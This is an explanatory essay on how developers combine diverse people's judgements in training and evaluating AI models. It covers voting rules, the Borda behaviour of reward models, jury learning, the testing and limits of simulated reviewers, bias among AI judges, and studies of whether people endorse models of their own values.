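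Pooled approval and majority voting both count every reviewer equally. If the panel is representative, pooled approval also estimates what share of the population would approve. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, and that many people think it gives even the losing side a reason to comply. This reason is stronger when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them.

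The main objection is that a small group may be outvoted every time. In the example, pooled approval would still be 78% even if all ten members of the smallest group rejected the model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented some demographic groups and built that bias into the models trained on the results.

Taking the mean of the group rates keeps small groups from being ignored, but it makes each member of the smallest group count six times as much as a member of the largest. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Splitting the largest group in two raises the mean from 63% to 70% without any change in individual verdicts.

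A developer can use this rule by accident. If it recruits equal numbers from each group, to measure small groups' views more precisely, and then pools the votes, it gets 63%. To estimate the population's approval from such a panel, it has to weight each group by its share of the population.

The minimum rule protects whichever group the model serves worst, because no majority can outvote that group. But it also lets a small group veto a model. If the company requires 50% approval in every group, six people in the smallest group can block a model that the other 94 reviewers approve. The rule can also favour a model that few reviewers approve. A rival with only 25% approval in every group would beat the model in the example, whose lowest rate is 20%.

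The veto is harder to defend when there are many small groups, because a group's approval rate can be low by chance. If 30 groups of ten reviewers are each drawn from a population in which 80% would approve, there is a 63% chance that at least one group's approval rate will be 50% or lower. Whether a veto is reasonable also depends on the objection. A group that receives dangerous medical advice in its own dialect has a stronger case for blocking a release than one that finds the chatbot's tone too casual. When a group's approval rate is low, a developer could therefore ask more of its members, and find out what they object to, before deciding.

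### Do these rules make a difference in training?

Developers can also apply such rules to rewards during training. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several, including one based on a formula that covers the range from the lowest group to the highest:

combined reward = (1/α) × log(average of e^(α × group reward))

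As α approaches 0, the formula gives the mean. A large negative α gives nearly the lowest reward, and a large positive α nearly the highest. For the example's rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, an α of −5 gives 0.40, which is between the mean and the minimum.

Srewa and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to predict answers to international opinion surveys, treating each country as a group. Their version of the formula gave more weight to countries that the model had matched poorly so far. They recommend it, but the differences in their results were small and mixed. In one test, where the model ranked the possible answers, their version had the best average score, at 0.61 compared with 0.58 for simple averaging. But the worst-matched country scored 0.47 under simple averaging, 0.45 under their version, and only 0.44 when the model was trained on the minimum reward, a rule designed to protect the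 worst-off group. The researchers acknowledge that these surveys may involve less conflict between groups than other material.

Ali and colleagues found larger differences when they trained seven language models on people's ratings of toxic answers. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, and averaging the ratings of each answer reduced it by 0.229. Taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158, and keeping only the answers all raters agreed on reduced it by 0.039. The amount of data explains some of this, because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers and the last method discarded those. But it doesn't explain why averaging did better than a majority vote, since both leave at most one rating per answer.

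In a separate comparison, models trained on women's ratings were only 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. The method of combining ratings therefore mattered more in this experiment than whether they came from women or men. However, all the prompts concerned gender, and a language model scored the results. A less toxic model also doesn't necessarily represent its raters better.

### How a reward model has already counted the votes

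Even if reviewers combine their verdicts carefully, the reward model they are judging may have combined its raters' values by a rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under certain assumptions, training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

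Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats B by 60 votes to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so it would win any head-to-head majority vote. The points give a different winner:

- A gets 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120 points.
- B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points.
- C gets 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40 points.

The Bradley–Terry formula produces this order because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate against its rivals equals its actual average. B won 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, an average of 70%. A won 60% against each rival, so B gets the higher score. Fitting the formula to these votes puts B about 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A.

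The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to appear in the data, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that the model can give each answer any score. Real datasets don't meet these conditions exactly. The example also shows that the answers a developer includes can change which of two others the reward model prefers. If nobody had compared anything with C, A would have won by 60 to 40.

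Ranking B first may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody puts it last and 40 people put A last. But neither majority voting nor the Borda count measures how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. The average gain is 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so the reward model learns to penalise it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer who needs to know how much something matters to people therefore has to ask them in another way.

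The Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. If the 60 people who prefer A pretended to rank B last, A would keep its 120 points, C would rise to 100, and B would fall to 80. To do this reliably, raters would need to know the other answers and coordinate, which is difficult in ordinary data collection but easier for an organised group.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range signals to reviewers that something missing from the data, such as who was judging, affects the score. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they mixed the two sets of comparisons without labels, the answers themselves explained only 53% of the variation, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The method detected a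 conflict the researchers already knew about, but it does not identify who disagrees or determine whose view should prevail.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare training methods by their distortion, which is the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by the average the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. The results depend on β, which measures how closely people's choices follow their real preferences. Nash learning, an alternative to standard RLHF, looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the example, it would choose A. Its distortion is about β/2, the lowest any method can guarantee. Standard RLHF has a distortion of at least about β, and depending on which pairs people compare, it can grow exponentially with β or have no upper limit. These are worst-case results, so they do not show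 how much satisfaction people lose with a typical chatbot.

### Jury learning

A developer can also make the choice of voters explicit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach for detecting toxic comments. The developer states which kinds of people should decide and how many seats each kind should have. A jury of 12 might have six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four ethnic groups.

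Each juror's vote is a prediction of how a real rater would vote. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The model learned from the text of the comments and from each rater's past ratings and demographic groups. For a new comment, the system draws 12 raters who fit the jury's seats, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median of these averages, along with how often a different draw would have changed the verdict.

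The developer can vary the jury by subject, for instance by adding women when a comment concerns women. The program can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic if its average rating is above 1. Six jurors from one group rate it 0.5 and six from another rate it 1.4, so the average is 0.95 and the comment passes. Moving one seat from the first group to the second raises the average to 1.025 and the comment fails, so a reviewer would know that the verdict depended on a single seat.

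The predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. A version given only the raters' groups missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The gain was largest where the standard model did worst, with the average error for Black raters falling from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the raters behind the original data, who were 74% White. Using these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The choice of jurors therefore matters, but this result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

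With jury learning, the developer still makes the choice, but others can see it and challenge it. The method also relies on predicted votes. Taking the median limits the damage from wrong predictions about a few jurors, but not from an error that affects most of them. Jury learning can only draw on people already in the dataset, so it can't make up for poor recruitment.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared jury learning with a newer model that takes raters' demographic traits into account. The newer model predicted ratings about as well on politeness and toxicity, and clearly better on a safety dataset whose raters often disagreed. It also took about half as long to train. Better predictions of individual ratings make any jury more accurate, but they don't help us decide who should sit on it.

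*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system that separates predicting people's preferences from combining them. It learns a small set of scores that all raters share and gives each rater their own weights for those scores. If an answer gets 3 on one shared score and 1 on another, a rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values it at 2.6, and a rater with the opposite weights values it at 1.4. Adding a new person takes only a few comparisons, because the system has to learn only that person's weights. The developer then chooses a voting rule to combine the predicted preferences and can replace it without changing the rest of the system. Reviewers could therefore apply majority rule, the Borda count and a group minimum to the same predictions. If the rules give different best answers, the developer has to justify its choice of rule as well as its choice of panel.

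## Can language models replace missing reviewers?

Jury learning can't represent a group that nobody recruited, but a language model seems to offer a way around this. It can rate thousands of answers at little cost, and a developer can tell it to answer as a member of the missing group, such as a retired farmer in Brazil.

A developer might use a language model as one more typical panel member when there are too few reviewers, or to simulate a particular group that the panel lacks. A model can do well as a typical panel member and still simulate a group badly, so each use needs its own test.

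### Swapping one rating in three

In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) describe a test for replacing a typical reviewer. It needs a set of items that at least three people have rated, but they don't have to be the same three people each time. The test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats.
2. For each item, draw three of its human ratings.
3. Copy each panel of three and replace one rating, chosen at random, with the language model's.
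4. Calculate the inter-rater agreement of the all-human panels and of the mixed panels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
5. Repeat this several hundred times and check whether agreement falls by more than a set margin.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − human agreement)

In this formula, c is the largest proportional increase in disagreement that the developer will accept, k is the panel size, and k_c is three, the panel size for which the researchers calibrated c. With human agreement of 0.40, c = 0.1 and panels of three, the margin is 0.1 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.06. If agreement in the mixed panels is 0.36, the loss of 0.04 is within the margin. The model passes only if the loss stays within the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions, so it could still fail if the results vary a lot. With panels of six, the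 margin would be 0.03, because a single rating affects agreement less in a larger panel.

Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 using simulated raters, for whom they knew the right answers. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

They then tried 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can handle every format, which left 201 pairings. The models passed in 71 pairings (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with at least one of up to five ways of prompting. Some of the increase may be luck, since each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass.

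Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed at inferring a restaurant reviewer's star rating from the text, but none passed at judging how persuasive arguments were or how severe hate speech was. In 49 of the 71 default passes, swapping in the model raised agreement. On a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, one rating from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.33.

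Higher agreement doesn't always mean better judgement, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with people. They could check the test against correct answers on one dataset, in which people had labelled small photographs, but judgements about values have no such answers. On the photographs, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

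The test is also unreliable when people barely agree, because a model that answers at random can pass. A panel of three has three pairs of raters, and after the swap only one pair is still two people. A model that answers at random, using each label about as often as people do, therefore removes about two-thirds of the agreement. If human agreement is 0.20, the loss of 0.13 exceeds the margin of 0.08, and the random model fails. If human agreement is 0.05, the loss of 0.03 is within the margin of 0.095, and the random model passes. The researchers recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs fall below that.

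### Passing with the pool and failing with a group

Passing the pooled test shows that a model resembles a typical member of the existing pool, who may not represent the views of a small group within it. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of two groups with different views. Models that followed the larger group usually passed. When the larger group dominated the pool, models that followed the smaller group rarely passed, even if they represented that group's views more accurately than its own members did. A developer who relied on the pooled test would then usually reject a faithful substitute for a minority reviewer.

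The researchers also ran the test within each demographic group in DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The raters' age, education, gender and race defined 13 overlapping groups of 7 to 75 people. Four models, each using its best prompt, passed against the whole pool of raters: Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Only Gemma passed in all 13 groups. Gemini and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx raters, and Luna failed in that group and two others.

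The pooled result could hide this because of who is on the panels. After the swap, two people remain on each panel of three. In 67% of panels drawn from this pool, neither of them is Latinx, and both are Latinx in only 3%. The pooled test therefore mostly compares the model with people who aren't Latinx.

These results were only slightly below the passing line. Each model also had 13 chances to fail. Even with a 95% chance of passing in each group, a model would pass in all 13 only 51% of the time if the results were independent. Three models failed in the same group, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared all three with the same 22 people. The sensible next step would be to collect more ratings from Latinx reviewers.

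A group-wise test needs about 100 items, each with at least three ratings from members of the group. A developer who has recruited nobody from a group therefore cannot test whether a language model can substitute for its members.

### How models misrepresent groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives two reasons to expect simulated group members to differ from real ones. First, people rarely state their identity in the text that language models learn from, and text that mentions a group may well have been written by an outsider. A model told to speak as a member may therefore sound like an outsider's idea of one. Second, training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's most typical answer over the range of answers its members would give.

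The researchers compared four language models with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. They used six measures of similarity to see which of these two sets of answers each model's answers were closer to.

When models were asked what life is like for a member of the group, their answers as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote about not being able to see images of crowds at the border. On political questions, the same problem appeared for young adults and women, but less often for White people.

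The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Suppose 60% of a group would accept a chatbot's answer and 40% would reject it. A model that always gives the majority's verdict will accept the answer every time, so asking again won't reveal the 40%. Wang and colleagues tried making GPT-4's output more random, but on most measures it became incoherent before it was as varied as people's answers. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often made the answers more like those of real group members, but differences remained.

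The models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also found no clear sign of misportrayal when the models judged whether a comment was toxic, which is the task closest to reviewing a chatbot. The identity in the prompt made little difference to these judgements. That avoids caricature, but it also means a different identity may not add a different view.

If simulated reviewers resemble outsiders, no single correction will fix their ratings. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text was about with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

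Asking people whether a simulation seems realistic is also an unreliable check. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants sometimes accepted familiar stereotypes and questioned unfamiliar ones. Comparing a simulation's answers with those of real group members avoids this problem.

### Simulating someone after a two-hour interview

The best evidence for simulation comes from models given much more than a person's demographic traits. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, updated November 2026) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions, and participants then completed surveys and experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General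 Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld these answers from the model and removed questions that overlapped closely with the material it received.

With only demographic traits, the model predicted 60.4% of answers correctly. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so the traits added about one point. Accuracy rose to 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, 79.5% of their answers matched.

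Richer information also made the simulated sample as a whole more realistic, although clear distortions remained:

| Measure | Demographic traits only | Interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
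| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

A panel simulated from demographic traits would therefore follow political lines much more closely than a real one. In a further check on 200 people, such simulations matched the person they represented 61% of the time, but matched a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. Simulations given the interview and survey matched the person 73% of the time and the simulation of no particular person 64% of the time.

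*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) had earlier found that detailed personal data made simulations of individuals only slightly more accurate than demographic traits did. Park and colleagues used different questions and a newer model, and either might explain why their results differed. Even in their study, the extra information did not improve predictions in games where people divided real money. The simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographic traits and 0.29 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's stated values but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

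Simulations can be more useful for predicting average responses than individual ones. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate representative American samples in 70 survey experiments that originally involved 119,330 people. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. However, Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and that accuracy was somewhat better for White and Republican samples. A simulated panel might therefore correctly predict which of two answers people prefer but exaggerate how much they prefer it.

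None of these experiments tested simulated people as reviewers of a reward model or a chatbot's answers. The interview method also requires a developer to find and interview real members of the missing group. But it could help a small number of recruits cover more answers. For instance, a developer might interview 50 people, use simulations of them to screen thousands of answers, and then show those people the most disputed ones. The interviews might not need to take two hours, because accuracy was still 67.1% when Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript.

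### When the reviewer is related to the model under review

A simulated reviewer provides less independent evidence if it shares training data or a base model with the system it is reviewing. Reward models can inherit a preference for freedom or love from their base models. Suppose a reward model built on Gemma gives higher scores to answers that stress family ties, and a simulated reviewer also built on Gemma rates those answers highly. The reviewer's rating may come from the shared base model, and real members of the group it simulates might object to the answers.

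Adding more simulated reviewers from the same model does not solve this. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, 100 simulated reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones, according to the survey formula for related raters.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge favours a model trained on the output of a model related to the judge. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged these "students" against one another. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40%. GPT-4o's 60% is then 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. If Gemini favours its own student to the same degree, the preference leakage score is also 20%.

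For GPT-4o and Gemini, the real score averaged 24% with one small model as the student and 28% with another. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16% and 22%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. The score measures only differences between two judges, so two judges with the same tastes would also score zero. The bias grew with the share of a student's training data that came from the related model, and it was worse on subjective questions, which are the most important ones to settle in a values review.

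Shared errors cause the same problem on questions with correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. Choosing a reviewer from another company should help, but may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that errors were correlated even between two different kinds of AI judge, and were still correlated with the vendors' more advanced models. Automated bias searches that use an LLM judge have the same weakness.

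Simulated reviewers can still suggest objections, because a real person can judge whether an objection is sound regardless of its source. Demographic labels may not be the best way to generate these objections. Wang and colleagues found that invented personal details, such as a favourite meal or a cat's name, usually produced a wider range of answers than race, gender or age.

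## Do people recognise their own values in the finished model?

Developers can ask real people whether the finished model represents what they care about. Simulated reviewers can't answer this on their behalf. If people say it does, the model meets the standard of endorsement. Few studies have asked this question directly. More often, researchers have asked people to approve a set of rules or a summary of their values, or have tested only whether a model predicts their choices.

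### Choosing between two models of oneself

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the oldest and most direct tests of whether people recognise their own values in a finished model. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, and the researchers asked staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations how the algorithm should choose.

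Each participant who completed the study built two models of their judgement. For the first, they answered at least 40 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last delivery. A program then fitted a weighted sum to their answers. For the second, they wrote their own scoring rules. Later they answered 50 new questions, and a researcher showed them both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y. The researcher also went through every question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant.

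Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the learned model as the better representation of their beliefs and five chose their own rules. Among the 14 with complete scores, the learned models matched 83% of the new answers on average and the rules matched 78%. Participants saw these matches and mismatches before choosing, so many of them may just have picked whichever matched more of their answers.

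The director of a shelter and food pantry did not recognise his values in the learned model. He chose his own rules instead, although they matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He distrusted his case-by-case answers and thought that a policy should follow from principles. To him, the model was more accurate because it copied choices that he did not stand behind.

A member of the charity's staff faced a similar conflict and decided the other way. Her rules favoured poorer areas, while her answers gave more weight to travel time. She liked how the rules pushed her beyond day-to-day thinking, but she chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. She might have approved either model if the researchers had shown her only one.

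The study was small, and many participants had finished the learned model last, so they may have chosen it because it reflected their latest thinking. Both models also belonged to the participant, so the study didn't test whether people could tell their own model from a stranger's.

Approving a model of oneself is also different from approving the system it becomes part of. The final algorithm combined the participants' models by a Borda count, with 46% of the votes going to the charity's staff. Participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer. One volunteer agreed that it was fair, because everyone had helped to create it, but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. The people who ate the food had no models of their own, and staff at the recipient organisations represented them.

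### What a weighted sum leaves out

People may struggle to recognise themselves in a model whose formula can't express how they think. In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, one participant put expected years of life first and considered dependents only when two patients were close on that measure. Suppose "close" means within five years, and a weighted-sum model gives 1 point for each year of life gained.

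- Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents. Patient B would gain 10 years and has three. The participant picks A, so each dependent must be worth less than 3.3 points.
- Patient C would gain 14 years and has no dependents. Patient D would gain 10 years and has one. The participant picks D, so a dependent must be worth more than 4 points.

No single weight fits both choices. A developer could add a rule for this participant, but other participants would need different rules. Some considered only whether there were any dependents, not how many, and some thought dependents mattered only if they were young.

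Keswani and colleagues also described five ways of making decisions and asked participants how well each matched their own. Many chose the weighted sum, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much, and many had used rules that a weighted sum can't express. People can therefore sincerely approve a general description of a model that would misrepresent them in particular cases.

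Some participants did not want an AI to copy their judgement exactly. They worried, for example, that being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped that an AI would be more impartial. Others feared that an impartial AI might lack empathy. Nobody in the study saw a model trained on their own answers, so the interviews show what such a model could miss but not whether people would have endorsed it.

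### When reflection changes the answer

If people work out their values partly by discussing them, a developer could build that discussion into training. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tried this in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* by having GPT-3.5 interview each person and then serve as that person's reward model.

In the first study, 21 people at a Canadian university watched a simulated agent pick apples and collect rubbish on a small grid shared with other agents. They had to say whether it behaved respectfully. After each person had commented on a few varied examples, the language model guessed which features they were using and suggested others that they might consider. It then asked about the example on which it was least certain, using this measure:

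uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

If the language model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.2. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, so a comment on that example should be more useful. Finally, the language model used the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

These personal reward models matched people's own later labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The figures there were 65% and 53%, but the result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

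Personal models mattered most where people disagreed. The 21 participants used 12 features to judge respect, and only two of them used the same set. A small neural network trained on everybody's labels did no better than chance, at 48%. On the car dilemmas, where people agreed more, a network trained on everybody's labels reached 77% and networks trained on each person's own labels reached 79%, both well ahead of the dialogue. But the networks had 30 labelled examples from each person, while the dialogue used about six.

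Several participants also revised their definitions of respect after the language model suggested features they had not considered. They may have come to understand their own values better, or they may have adopted the language model's ideas. The accuracy figures don't show which happened, because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. A suggestion that changed someone's mind would also have changed their labels, and the reward model had a record of the suggestion, so it could predict those labels in either case. A developer could check by having people label some cases before the conversation and again a few weeks after it.

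Blair and colleagues measured prediction. They did not show people the finished reward model's verdicts and ask whether they endorsed them.

### What a difference of 0.19 points supports

A developer can also skip the interview and start from a questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used one with 57 items that measures how much a person cares about 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and caring. For each request for advice, their system works out which values to stress:

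priority = importance to the user × relevance to the question

Importance is measured against the user's own average, so it can be negative, and relevance is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a user's importance scores are 1.2 for achievement, 1.5 for tradition and −0.4 for caring. If a question about a job offer fully involves achievement and caring but only partly involves tradition, multiplying importance by relevance gives priorities of 1.2 for achievement, 0.75 for tradition and −0.4 for caring. The system then instructs the language model to favour achievement and tradition and to give caring less weight.

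Using a person's value profile can reverse the model's advice. In one example, a photographer or writer was offered a dream six-month residency but had duties at home, helping elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins. The ordinary model recommended staying, but the versions that used the person's value profile, which put achievement and independence first, recommended going.

To see whether people could detect the difference, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 participants read ten answers each, half from the ordinary model and half from one prompted with target values. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of six values, which gave 3,060 ratings.

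| Values rated | Ordinary model | Prompted model | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | 4.44 | 4.62 | 0.19 | 0.031 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

A difference of 0.19 is equivalent to about one rating in five rising by a single point. Even without personalisation, the target values scored 1.2 points higher than the irrelevant ones, presumably because the question already involved them, so the prompt added little. The difference would also not be statistically significant at the usual threshold after a strict correction for three comparisons, though the target values were the obvious ones to test.

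The other two rows make the result more believable, because a general tendency to rate the prompted model higher would have raised them too. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that prompting moves answers in the intended direction, but it tested only the mildest method. A version with extra training scored higher when a language model rated the answers, but people did not rate its values.

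The ratings don't measure endorsement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told participants to ignore how much they cared about each value and whether they agreed with the advice, because people asked whether an answer reflects their values may respond to its other qualities instead. A user could agree that an answer strongly expresses achievement and still think it is bad advice.

Some users would probably recognise themselves less than others would. When the researchers prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correlation between a user's priorities and the values in the answers was 0.42 for people who cared most about universal concern for others, but 0.26 for people who cared most about dominance. A language model supplied these ratings too. The researchers suspect that chatbots' default training makes caring and cautious values easier to express.

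### How to build a moral graph

A model for the public can't simply follow each person's profile. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed asking people which values are wiser in a given situation and recording the answers in a moral graph. They tried the method with GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, on 500 Americans chosen to match the population on age, sex and political affiliation.

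Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant gave a slogan, the chatbot asked about a real choice they had made and what they had paid attention to when making it.

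GPT-4 summarised the interview as a values card, with a title and a list of things to attend to. The list was supposed to include only what the person cared about for its own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but only the wish for an intimate setting belongs on the card. If the new card closely matched an existing one, participants saw the existing card instead.

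To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about a person who moves from one value to another. In one, a parent stops trying to instil discipline and tries to spark the child's curiosity, after realising that both were ways to give the child a sense of achievement. Participants read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers defined a value as wiser than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. When most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the graph gained an edge (arrow) from the first value to the second, labelled with the context.

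The last step ranks the values with PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. In a simple version with the usual settings, every value starts with 0.15 points and passes on 85% of its score, shared equally among the values judged wiser than it. Suppose participants judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B:

- A = 0.15
- B = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.28
- C = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39

A simple count would give B and C one win each. PageRank puts C first because C beat B, which had beaten A. This assumes that people who prefer B to A and C to B would also prefer C to A, although nobody in the example compared C with A.

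The finished graph had 85 values and 100 edges. Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence that it could bring out relevant experience. Among 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". This card rose in the PageRank order as more participants' judgements were added, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is a single case, and a different set of values might give a different result.

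### What did the 89% agree to?

After the process, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own value and two of its neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. In this sample of 500, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position, with a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points.

The meaning of the 89% figure is less certain because the paper describes it in more than one way. The main account is about whether people found a position fair, but an appendix cites the figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix's claim is much stronger, since someone can find the position fair without endorsing the winning value over their own.

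Participants also judged only three cards and did not review the other 82 values, so their approval can't show that the whole graph was right.

GPT-4 wrote the cards that people approved, as well as the stories intended to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The researchers could test this by writing a second story for each pair of cards, in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If readers found both changes wise, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than people's values.

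One published interview shows how a card can omit a condition set by the participant. A Christian participant received a card called "Religious Adherence", which was about ChatGPT helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it for Christians but objected to encouraging anyone in another faith. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and would not guide conversations with all users. After objecting again, the participant agreed to the card "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot accepted the submission. But the card's text did not include this condition, and the cards were meant for a shared graph that could shape a model for everybody.

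In a separate question, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented. The researchers also ran two comparison exercises, each with 300 people, in which participants voted on short statements. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant question. However, each of its participants had a personal interview and received a summary of their own values, so they may have been responding partly to the attention.

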